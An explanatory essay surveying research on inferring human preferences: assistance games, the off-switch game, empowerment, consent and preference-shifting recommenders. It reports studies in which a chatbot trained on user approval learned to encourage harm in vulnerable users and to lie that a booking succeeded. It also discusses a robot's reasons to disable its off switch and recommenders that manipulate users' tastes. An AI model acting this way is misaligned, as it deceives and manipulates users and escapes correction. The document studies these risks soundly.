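A rival explanation of the naive person predicts the same behaviour. Suppose that they enjoy signing up for things, so that buying is worth +1, while exercise is worth −1 and brings no benefit. They still value buying at +1 beforehand and exercising at −1 afterwards. Since the probabilities in the noisy model depend only on these gaps, the two explanations also predict the same frequency of mistakes. Suppose an adviser wants to remove the person's bias towards the present by counting all periods equally. On the original numbers, exercising after buying the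 membership is worth −16 + 30 = 14, so the person should exercise. On the rival numbers it is worth −1, so they should go home. The adviser cannot tell from the behaviour which advice is better.

### The inversion problem

Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a similar difficulty in practice. Designers train many algorithms to predict behaviour, hoping to learn about a mental state that nobody has measured. Inferring that mental state from the behaviour is called the inversion problem. For example, a recommender system predicts clicks, but its designers want to know what people like. A medical program predicts what a radiologist will write about an X-ray, when its designers want the radiologist's considered judgement.

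Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare inferring what people want from their behaviour to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to come back, and working out the surroundings from that requires the physics of sound in water. Inferring what people want from what they do requires psychology in the same way. Radiologists, for instance, may make as many as 25 percent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, and a program trained on their diagnoses will also learn to imitate the ones they made when tired. As far as Kleinberg and Mullainathan know, the developers of such programs typically don't collect data on how long the radiologist had been working.

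Doctors can sometimes find out whose reading of an X-ray was right by following the patient, but no comparable check will show whether the pantry's owner really wanted the Doritos. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that eating records alone, however many there are, can't supply the account of the owner's psychology needed to infer what they want from what they eat.

### Preferences formed in the asking

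All of this assumes that people have a definite ranking of their options. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) summarises psychological evidence against this assumption and applies it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training of chatbots on people's comparisons. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described preference reversals, in which people choose A over B but give B the higher number when they value each separately. In the classic example, many people choose a bet that will probably win a small sum over a long shot at a larger one, but put a higher price on the long shot. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no complete ranking and build their preferences on the spot from whatever seems relevant.

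*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) concludes that human feedback reflects the interface used to collect it as well as people's preferences. The feedback can still be meaningful. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* accepts that someone who picks A over B in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that developers can defensibly train on it.

The problem is probably worst for unfamiliar or value-laden questions. Someone who has eaten Doritos for twenty years knows whether they like the taste, but they may have no settled view on whether they would rather be the sort of person who keeps none in the house. Two patient friends could each help them think it through and lead them to different conclusions, so even their considered preference would depend on who had helped them.

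### Ways out

People constantly guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what counts as sensible behaviour that observation alone could not have taught them. Programmers could build some of these assumptions into a program. For example, assuming that people usually do roughly what is good for them would rule out the anti-rational sweet hater.

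The same behaviour can suggest different desires, depending on which mistakes we assume a person makes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. Most people would say that the student underestimated the work. A program that attributed the missed deadline to a weakness for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again. People also disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Amos Tversky in which participants gave different answers about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Whoever writes assumptions about rationality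 into a program has to take sides in such disagreements.

Another possibility is to learn how a person errs from tasks where their goal is known, then correct for the same errors elsewhere. Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated people who walked around small grids looking for rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted, and half of them also chose partly at random. The researchers then measured how much of the possible reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the inferred rewards.

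| How the program modelled the person's planning | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it without known rewards, starting from a near-perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Assumed noisy but rational choices | 79.7% |
| Assumed perfectly rational choices | 67.0% |
| Learned it without known rewards or a starting assumption | 2.6% |

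The last row is roughly what one would expect from the theorem. The other rows favour learning, but the programs in the table used a neural network that could only approximate planning, which limited their performance. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, a program that assumed perfect rationality and planned exactly reached 98.1 percent, against 86.9 percent for the one that had learned from known rewards. But the exact program did very badly with some of the noisy simulated people, and averaged only 71.9 percent overall.

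None of the data came from real people, who may make different errors in different areas of life. For example, someone's mistakes at chess may reveal little about their weakness for sweets. People also change as they learn, but earlier attempts to model human error assume that behaviour stays fixed, according to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026).

The method also needs tasks in which the goal really is known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests that a tennis player who is serving wants to win the game, which seems a safe assumption. In other games, the goal can be harder to infer. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, whose hand loses only if her opponent Bob holds one unlikely pair of cards. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may expect to win, given the odds, and want the money. Or she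 may expect to lose, given Bob's confidence, and want to flatter him because she is attracted to him. Knowing how her mind reached the decision could show which explanation is right, but only if we knew what each step meant. Brain recordings raise the same difficulty.

A third approach is to combine different kinds of evidence. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that clicking on an article is more automatic than reading it to the end or writing a comment. When these measures disagree, clicks are probably a poor guide to what the person likes. But the more deliberate measures also have errors. Working out what someone would do without any automatic behaviour requires a mathematical model that psychologists mostly have not yet built.

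Other evidence can still distinguish between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. An adviser could ask the naive gym member whether they expect exercise to do them any good, since the benefits are 30 under the original explanation and 0 under its rival. This assumes that the member knows the answer and gives it honestly, but that is a much weaker assumption than a complete theory of how they plan.

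Partial corrections have worked before. Eye-tracking studies showed that people tend to click on search results near the top of the page even when better ones appear lower down. Search engineers improved their rankings by correcting for this tendency, without a full account of what searchers want. Kleinberg and Mullainathan similarly suggest that the pantry could supply all the fruit and vegetables its owner eats, while leaving open whether the owner wants the Doritos.

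## Theory: systems that follow preferences and systems that fix outcomes

A counterfactual test separates preference-tracking systems from outcome-imposing ones. The test compares the outcomes O(θ) that result from different preferences θ when everything else stays the same. The outcome changes with θ in a preference-tracking system but is the same for every θ in an outcome-imposing one.

Many systems follow preferences in some respects and fix outcomes in others. For example, a pantry might order any vegetable its owner likes but never order snacks. It follows the owner's taste in vegetables but imposes a diet without snacks. Whether a system follows preferences or fixes outcomes therefore depends on which alternative preferences one considers.

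The table applies the test to five ways of designing an assistant. In every row the household likes carrots, and carrots arrive.

| Design | Why carrots arrive | What if the household had wanted Doritos? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | An insurer put them on the order list | Carrots arrive anyway |
| Acting on an inferred preference | The pantry inferred the preference from past meals | Doritos arrive, if past meals revealed the preference |
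| Assistance game | The pantry inferred the preference, and asked if it was unsure | Doritos arrive, unless the pantry was wrong and too sure to ask |
| Preserving options | The pantry put both within reach, and the household took carrots | The household takes Doritos |
| Informed consent | The pantry proposed carrots, and the household agreed | The household refuses, and no carrots arrive |

### Fixed targets and unspoken preferences

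The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the first design the "standard model" of AI (Wright, 2023, *Humanity Compatible*). He objects that a capable system may pursue a fixed target in ways that nobody foresaw. The design also fails the counterfactual test, even when the target is exactly what the person wants. For example, if a pantry is set up in January to match its owner's stated tastes and is never updated, a change of taste in June would make no difference.

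A system that infers a preference and acts on it without asking usually does better. But the preference can affect the outcome only through behaviour that the system observes and interprets correctly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which this fails. A person and a robot are building a shape out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person will add one more, followed by the robot. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

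Suppose the robot starts 75 percent sure that the person wants the tall shape. Like ordinary IRL, it assumes that the person builds as if they were alone. Someone who wanted the wide shape would then always place their block at the side, and someone who wanted the tall one would do so half the time. Out of eight people, two would want the wide shape and place a block at the side, and so would three of the six who wanted the tall one. So when the person places a block at the side, the robot's confidence in the wide shape rises only to two in five, or 40 percent. It puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person had placed their block on top, the robot would have put its block at the side, which also makes the tall shape.

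The person gets the tall shape whatever they want or do. The same happens whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure that the person wants the tall shape. A system that tries to follow a preference can therefore impose an outcome without anyone intending it.

### The assistance game

In an assistance game, the person is a second player who can respond to the machine and teach it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the structure. At each step, the person and the robot both see the state of the world, s, and choose actions, a(H) and a(R). Both then receive the same reward:

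R(s, a(H), a(R); θ)

Here θ stands for the person's preferences, which only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the person act. It aims throughout to get the person what they want. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should make them a cup, not try to get coffee for itself.

Since both players gain when the robot learns, the person has a reason to teach it. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that started with no idea of their preferences would infer from this that they mainly wanted staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person made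 one of each instead, worth 1, the robot would infer that they valued the two about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50, so the person would give up 0.02 to gain 4.1.

The same kind of reasoning solves the problem with the blocks. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac let the robot assume that the person considers how it will react. Someone who wants the tall shape then does slightly better to place their block on top, because this removes any doubt about their goal. A block at the side therefore signals that the person wants the wide shape, however sure the robot was of the tall one. Their proof assumes a perfectly rational person and covers only tasks in which each goal has its own signal that the person can send without losing anything.

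Computing the best strategies for an assistance game is usually very hard, and for years researchers solved only toy problems. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, where the house could have any of more than 10^400 designs. A simulated player working alone completed 70.8 percent of the house and placed or broke 200 blocks. With the assistant, the player completed 79.8 percent with 158 actions. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant.

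It also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others. A player who wanted high walls would presumably have left the blocks alone.

### When to ask

An assistant that is unsure what someone wants can act on its best guess, do nothing, or ask. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +60 or −40 to the person. Acting yields 30 − 20 = 10 on average, and doing nothing yields 0. Asking would yield 30 on average if the person never made mistakes, because they would approve the action only when it was good.

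Now suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability e. They approve the good action with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so asking yields

½ × 60(1 − e) − ½ × 40e = 30 − 50e

This is more than 10 only if e is below 0.4.

The calculation is a simple version of the one in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), where a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person switch it off. The paper proves that if the person is rational, letting them decide is never worse in expectation than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. In the paper's model of less rational people, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, whereas e here is the same for both answers.

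The more confident the system is, the fewer mistakes it can tolerate.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of asking | Asking is better if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 30 − 50e | 40% |
| 70% | 30 | 42 − 54e | 22% |
| 90% | 50 | 54 − 58e | 7% |
| 100% | 60 | 60 − 60e | Never |

A system that models people as irrational therefore stops deferring to them. Sometimes this is reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

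But a pantry could reach the same conclusion about its owner. If it attributes their taste for Doritos to weakness of will and puts e at 0.5, asking is worth 5 and acting is worth 10, so it will act without asking. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behaviour alone cannot show whether the owner is often mistaken or wants something the pantry does not expect. If the pantry has misjudged the owner, it may count their complaints as further mistakes. Once it stops asking, it is again acting on an inferred preference, and the owner has lost the easiest way to correct it.

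Designers could make the system less certain about what the person wants. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants defers more but achieves less for the person. Their model assumes the person is the robot's only source of information. If there were others, the robot might have reason to disable its off switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

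*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that giving people more information does not always help either, because a system may have less reason to defer to someone who knows more. For example, an automated pantry might be about to order milk during a recall that its data show affects only another brand. An owner who has not heard about the recall will approve the order, so asking does no harm. An owner who has heard about the recall, but not which brand it affects, will refuse good milk. The pantry therefore does better not to ask the second owner, who knows more.

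### Helping without knowing the goal

Another approach avoids inferring preferences and tries to give the person control over what happens next. Researchers measure this control with a quantity called empowerment. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define the empowerment of a state s as

E(s) = max I(A; S | s)

where A is a sequence of actions of fixed length and S is the state it leads to. I is mutual information, the amount one would learn about the final state, on average, by finding out which actions the person took. The maximum is over all possible ways of choosing the actions. If every sequence of actions leads reliably to one state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. For example, someone who can leave a room by four doors to four different places has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If two of the doors lead to the same place,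 they have log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If only one door opens, they have none.

A system that maximises empowerment does not use information about what the person wants, so it would give anyone the same options. The outcome still depends on the person's preferences, because the person chooses among those options. The counterfactual test therefore has to cover outcomes as well as the system's actions.

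Du and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated person in the middle of a grid, with a heavy block on each side. A robot could move the blocks but was not told which square the person was trying to reach.

| How the robot decided what to do | Person reached the goal | Average steps when they did |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
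| Inferred the goal from all the squares | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximised empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

In the cases where inference failed, the robot had pushed a block onto the person's real goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the robot no new information. Maximising empowerment avoided this problem, but the person took longer to reach the goal.

In a second experiment, 20 people tried to land a spacecraft in a game with the help of an automatic copilot. They succeeded 33 percent of the time when the copilot's reward included a rough measure of empowerment, and 17 percent of the time when it didn't. They also rated their control somewhat higher with empowerment included, but the difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of questions. When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover. Hovering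 keeps many landing places within reach, but if the craft never lands, the outcome is the same wherever the pilot wanted to land.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) uses effective empowerment, which measures how much the person's actual choices affect the future. The paper proves that high effective empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward if the person chooses well apart from some noise, every state is reachable, and the measure covers a long enough future. The proof also assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all the states, which does not describe real people well. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated cook scored 91 points with an assistant using this method, 69 with one that acted at random and 39 with one that tried to infer rewards.

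The main objection to this approach is that people often want to close off options. Myers and colleagues note that having a child leaves a family with far fewer holiday choices, yet nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children. Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference, since inference works better when the system knows the possible goals. That would help in the family's case but bring back the risk of inferring the wrong goal.

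In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to programming. They trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where a language model's predictions become uncertain, reasoning that the programmer has a real choice to make at these points. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a standard one 78 percent of the time and accepted its suggestions 31 percent more often. But a language model may predict a step with confidence even when the programmer would have wanted to think about it, and the assistant will then write that step without stopping.

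Giving one person more options can leave others with fewer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduling assistant that keeps a manager's calendar flexible by repeatedly reserving scarce meeting rooms. In the paper's simulations, an assistant that maximised one user's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27 to 96 percent of the environments, depending on the conditions. The outcomes might then depend closely on the user's preferences and hardly at all on the bystander's.

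### Acting only with consent

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that systems should act only with informed consent, instead of trying to measure and maximise autonomy. In his rough definition, a person consents to something if they want the system to do it and understand the consequences. They might consent to a range of plans, with some idea of how likely each one is, so the system could do a complicated task without asking about every step.

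A consent-based system asks even when it expects a better result from acting without asking. In the earlier example with e at 0.5, it would ask and expect 5 points, while an assistance-game system would act and expect 10. The person gives up some expected benefit in exchange for a veto.

However, someone who wants Doritos can veto carrots and still not get Doritos. The system's proposals limit how far the outcome can follow their preferences, so whoever designs the proposals is also a choice architect.

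A more powerful party can also produce consent. In *Consent across power differentials* (2024), Ramana Kumar gives the example of a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in each situation. The babysitter determines the child's answer by choosing the situation, perhaps without meaning to. Kumar argues that any measure of whether one is respecting someone's wishes has this weakness. Demski's requirement that people understand the consequences would rule out lying to them, but the babysitter could steer the child without lying. Kumar thinks that people need the chance to change their minds and seek redress, and that the only real solution may be to reduce the difference in power and make decisions jointly.

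### Following intentions while depleting agency

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew argue that even a system that faithfully follows people's intentions will gradually take away their agency, by which they mean their control over the world. Intentions have causes, they point out, and a system that helps people choose becomes one of those causes. They also argue that a system with many objectives will sacrifice the harder ones for the easier ones, and so will sacrifice agency if it is just one of those objectives. People may not notice the loss, because they can still feel in control.

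They illustrate this with a simulated person who has four possible actions, all equally rewarding in the long run. The value of each action drifts at random, and an AI system slightly raises the value of the one it recommends. Although this push is only 1/200 as strong as the random changes, the person ends up choosing a single action almost all the time. This can happen because the random changes mostly cancel out, while the push accumulates. If each random change is one unit up or down, the net change after 10,000 steps is typically about 100 units, while a steady push of 1/200 of a unit adds up to 50.

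The simulated person earns more reward with the system than without it, which makes the loss of choice hard to detect by asking whether people are getting what they want. But the push is built into the simulation, so the result does not support the claim that intent-aligned systems are "guaranteed" to reduce agency.

Mitelut and colleagues propose that systems should evaluate agency separately from reward and be penalised for any action that removes one of the goals open to a person. One reader of their summary replied that wanting to have choices is a typical human value, so a system that had properly learned what people value would leave them good options without a separate rule. The rejoinder was that agency needs priority over other values because human values can give way under pressure. The reader's argument is convincing for a system that has learned everything people value, but a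 system that had missed only the value of choosing would have no reason to avoid taking choices away.

### When the person has no part in the decision

Du and colleagues imagine someone trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could clear a path or carry the person. Suppose it knows exactly where they want to go and carries them to the garden. It would have carried them to the kitchen if they had wanted to go there, so it passes the counterfactual test, even though the person did nothing but want to go somewhere.

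In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2018), the philosopher David Enoch distinguishes nonalienation from sovereignty, two concerns that this example separates. Roughly, a person has nonalienation when their life fits their own deep commitments, and sovereignty when they have the final say. A system that tracks considered preferences perfectly could secure nonalienation without sovereignty.

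A different counterfactual test would detect the missing part by holding the person's preferences fixed and checking whether the outcome would have changed if they had decided differently. Wright describes a patient who refuses a treatment because they are afraid of the pain, even though they know it would serve their overall good. A system that satisfies preferences over whole lives might conclude that the patient really wants the treatment, and force or manipulate them into having it. The system would have left the patient alone if they had ranked possible lives differently, but with their actual ranking, they would get the treatment whether or not they refused it.

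## Theory and simulation: systems that can change the preferences they serve

A system can satisfy people by changing what they get or what they want. The smart pantry can stock the food its owner likes, or it can give the owner a taste for the food it already stocks. In an assistance game, only the first is possible, because the person's preferences θ stay fixed while the robot learns about them. If a system can also change θ, a person's satisfaction is no longer good evidence that the system has served them well.

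*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. It would then ignore her instruction, and she would eat fast food without guilt. Her satisfaction would be real, but she might have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the instruction.

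### Reward functions that move

Reinforcement learning usually works with a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of them, R(θ), one for each condition θ the person could come to be in. Each action a can then change both the state of the world, s, and the person:

(s, θ) → (s′, θ′) with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Here θ covers anything that affects how the person judges the system's actions, including moods and beliefs. A person in one condition can also judge what happens to them in another. For example, someone sober may object to what they will happily do when drunk.

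The main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a recommender can show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which returns him to his natural state. Bob originally values seeing this material at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he values them at 100 and −100. Suppose the recommender adds up Bob's rewards, measuring each by the preferences he has at the time.

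| Steps | Total if it leaves Bob alone | Total if it shows conspiracies every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The first push lowers the total by 100 because the original Bob judges it, but the altered Bob judges every later one, so influencing him is worthwhile for the system from the third step. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning typically count clicks as they happen, and Carroll and colleagues regard this as roughly the same way of calculating the total.

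Over three or more steps, the best plan is to show Bob conspiracies whichever condition he starts in. Judged by his starting preferences, the recommender is therefore an outcome-imposing system. Yet from the second step on, he gets what he wants at the time, so a satisfaction survey would show no problem.

The argument that the recommender leaves Bob better off overall assumes that the numbers are right and that 100 points to the altered Bob are worth the same as 100 points to the original one. Philosophers and economists dispute the second assumption. The original Bob can't protect himself by exaggerating. If he rated his first exposure at −1,000, influencing him would still produce a higher total from the thirteenth step, and the altered Bob could exaggerate in return.

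Carroll and colleagues prove that the result holds beyond Bob's particular numbers, for a class of simple cases in which the person can change once and never change back. If the altered person's long-run average reward is higher than any the system could achieve without altering them, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do better by altering them.

Serving the preferences people start with can also leave them worse off by the preferences they later have. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it brings him no happiness. He isn't pursuing it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it. An assistant that serves his initial preference pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, where he loses 10 points per step as judged by the preferences he has as a poet.

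### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose. They differ mainly in which of a person's possible preferences judge each step.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Does it push Bob? | Does it push Derek? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at that step | Yes, over three steps or more | No |
| Final | Those the person ends up with | Yes | Yes |
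| Initial | Those the person started with | No | Yes |
| Natural-shift | Those the person would have had without the system | No | Yes |
| Constrained | Those the person has at that step, but the system must not alter how they develop | No | No |
| Myopic | Those the person has now, looking one step ahead | No | Yes |
| Privileged | One set that the designer selects | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
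| Pareto-efficient with unanimous improvement | All those the person could come to have, none of which may rate the plan worse than doing nothing | No | No |

The final objective gives a system the most freedom to influence people. A single push is enough with Bob, because the altered Bob then judges that push. With Derek, the best plan is to keep him writing until the last step and then let him go, so that the ambitious Derek looks back on his years of poetry with approval. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so a chatbot can get better ratings by flattering them or hiding information.

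The initial objective can also lock people in. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one and would push him back if he recovered. Updating the system from time to time might not help, since by then he would ask for more of the same.

The natural-shift objective allows for the ways people change on their own, but an assistant following it would still push Derek, because he would have gone on dreaming of poetry without the assistant. The objective also gives the assistant no reason to help people develop further than they would have alone.

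A designer might well choose the person's considered preferences as the privileged objective. The designer would first have to find out what those preferences are, and a system that serves them could still eliminate them. For example, if Derek still has his ambition after thinking carefully about it, the system will turn him into someone who no longer has it.

Only the constrained objective and the unanimous one leave both Bob and Derek alone. Their weakness is that they also leave Diana on the sofa, tired and scrolling through her phone, when an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. Diana doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, but when she is energised she wants the trainer to nudge her, even at times when she is tired.

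Some people will think that is right, since she asked not to be bothered. But Carroll and colleagues gave Diana's case the same numbers as Bob's, so no rule based only on those numbers can leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants. In these cases the designer knows what the person wants in every condition and how each action would change them, but still cannot tell from this what the system should do.

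### Why planning less far ahead does not help

A recommender that looked only one or two steps ahead would not change Bob's preferences. A short planning horizon rules out some kinds of influence because they take too long to carry out or to produce a reward. But it also leaves out of the recommender's planning any later harm from influence that is rewarded immediately.

Suppose an honest headline is worth 2 points to a reader each time. Clickbait is worth 3, but it leaves the reader disillusioned, so every later headline is worth only 1. A system that plans one step ahead chooses clickbait. Over four steps, honest headlines total 8 points and starting with clickbait totals 6, so a system that planned four steps ahead would choose honest headlines. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons.

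A short horizon also makes a system less useful. For example, a tutoring system that planned only one exercise ahead would be unlikely to teach a student long division.

### Simulated recommenders

Researchers can't directly check whether a recommender has changed a real user's preferences, but in a simulation they specify the preferences themselves. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represented each simulated user's taste as a direction on a circle and started everyone near 130 degrees. Users chose items by the logit formula, and their tastes drifted towards ones the recommendations would more easily satisfy. The researchers also made users choose more predictably when their tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees, so that a recommender could earn more engagement by shifting tastes there.

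The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the next step and another to maximise it over the long term. They then used three methods to value the items users picked. The last column uses the tastes users would have developed if the recommendations had been random, which the researchers treat as natural development.

| Recommender | Value by users' tastes at the time | Value by their initial tastes | Value by their natural tastes |
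|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Users were most engaged with the long-term recommender, but the items it recommended had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The next-step recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less. Training the long-term recommender to do well on all three measures removed most of the shift but reduced engagement by about 30 percent. The paper calls this a slight loss, though a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree.

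A real company would have to estimate these figures from clicks. When the researchers tried this with a model trained on simulated click histories, it ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the long-term one, estimating its value by users' initial tastes at 1.28 when the true value was −0.08. The method also needs an assumption about how tastes lead to choices. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setup in which a recommender would benefit from shifting tastes. The experiment shows that a recommender can find and use such an opportunity, but not how often one arises with real users.

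*SimUSER* (2025) found a related effect when language models played 50 film viewers whose recommender offered only action and horror. When asked to rate randomly selected films, the simulated viewers tended to rate these genres higher than before, particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations. The language models may have learned this pattern from what people have written about viewers, so it is weak evidence about real viewers. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes more generally that simulations of recommenders rely on assumptions that may not hold outside them.

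One such assumption is that users are passive. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who click less when they notice their opinions drifting. Suppose a user's original opinion is 0 and the platform always recommends content at 1. After each click, the new opinion is a weighted average, with a weight of 0.5 on the original opinion, 0.3 on the current one and 0.2 on the content. If the user always clicks, their opinion settles at about 0.29. If they then stop clicking, the weights become 0.625 on the original opinion and 0.375 on the current one, and the opinion falls to 0.04 in two steps.

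In the model, a reactive user lowers their chance of clicking whenever their opinion has moved beyond a set tolerance. If the recommendations and their friends' opinions are far enough from the user's original opinion, this chance falls towards zero and the platform loses its direct influence. Some of its influence can still reach the user through friends who keep clicking. The defence works only for people who remember their original opinion and want to return to it, and Bob does not want to return once he has changed.

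### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Language models can influence the people who rate them more directly, by talking to them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with ordinary safety training, on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated ones, then repeated the process.

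Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage simulated users who wanted to take drugs or steal. It also learned to say a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. When users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead. The researchers had arranged for those who went ahead to enjoy it and give better ratings, a setup they call unrealistic.

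In these runs every user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then repeated the therapy conversations with a population in which only 2 percent of users did so and the rest rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2 percent and kept advising the others properly. If it had treated everyone alike, encouraging harm would have lost it far more approval than it gained. It could please both groups because it could use what users revealed about themselves to distinguish between them. The background descriptions of the vulnerable users included hints that they were gullible or dependent, but the result also held without these hints. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, since a chatbot usually has no information about them.

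The obvious remedies worked only partly. Adding standard safety examples to the training data made little difference to the therapy conversations, even when these examples made up 75 percent of the data. Having another language model veto harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task it stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The trained chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

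All these conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, which is further evidence against relying on short horizons. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm.

The users in the experiment were simulated, and what they wanted mostly did not change. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and distinguish it from deeper, more lasting changes to people's preferences or values. Alice's assistant changed her attitude to fast food, whereas the booking chatbot only deceived its user, which earned it a better rating. The experiment is therefore good evidence that systems trained on approval are rewarded for influencing whoever gives it, but only indirect evidence about influence on preferences.

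*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that manipulative chatbot answers still affected users' behaviour a week later, and that the effects were strongest when the answers appealed to authority or emotion. This also does not show that preferences changed, because people can go on acting on bad advice without any change in what they value.

### Regulating how preferences develop

Several of the eight objectives are designed to prevent influence. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) regard influence as unavoidable and often welcome, since schools and doctors also try to change what people want. They propose that a system should pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being over time, but only through plans that meet constraints on how the person changes.

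One proposal divides preferences into layers, from passing urges through practical goals and identity to lasting values. Under this proposal, the system should not set these layers against each other, and the person should endorse the whole course of events when they look back from the end of it. The system must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape the person's preferences. The less sure it is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

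The remaining constraint limits influence itself. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the preferences one expects the person to have at time t with the system and those one expects under some baseline, such as no system at all. The designer sets a cap δ and a budget B, and requires that

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Suppose a household's liking for Doritos would be 5.0 out of 10 with an ordinary cupboard and is 5.3 with the pantry. The gap is 0.3, and if it lasts 12 months it uses 3.6 of the budget. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on how fast preferences may shift, but as written it limits the size of the gap at any moment. If the designer restarted the comparison every year from the household's current taste, the pantry could still change that taste a lot in small steps.

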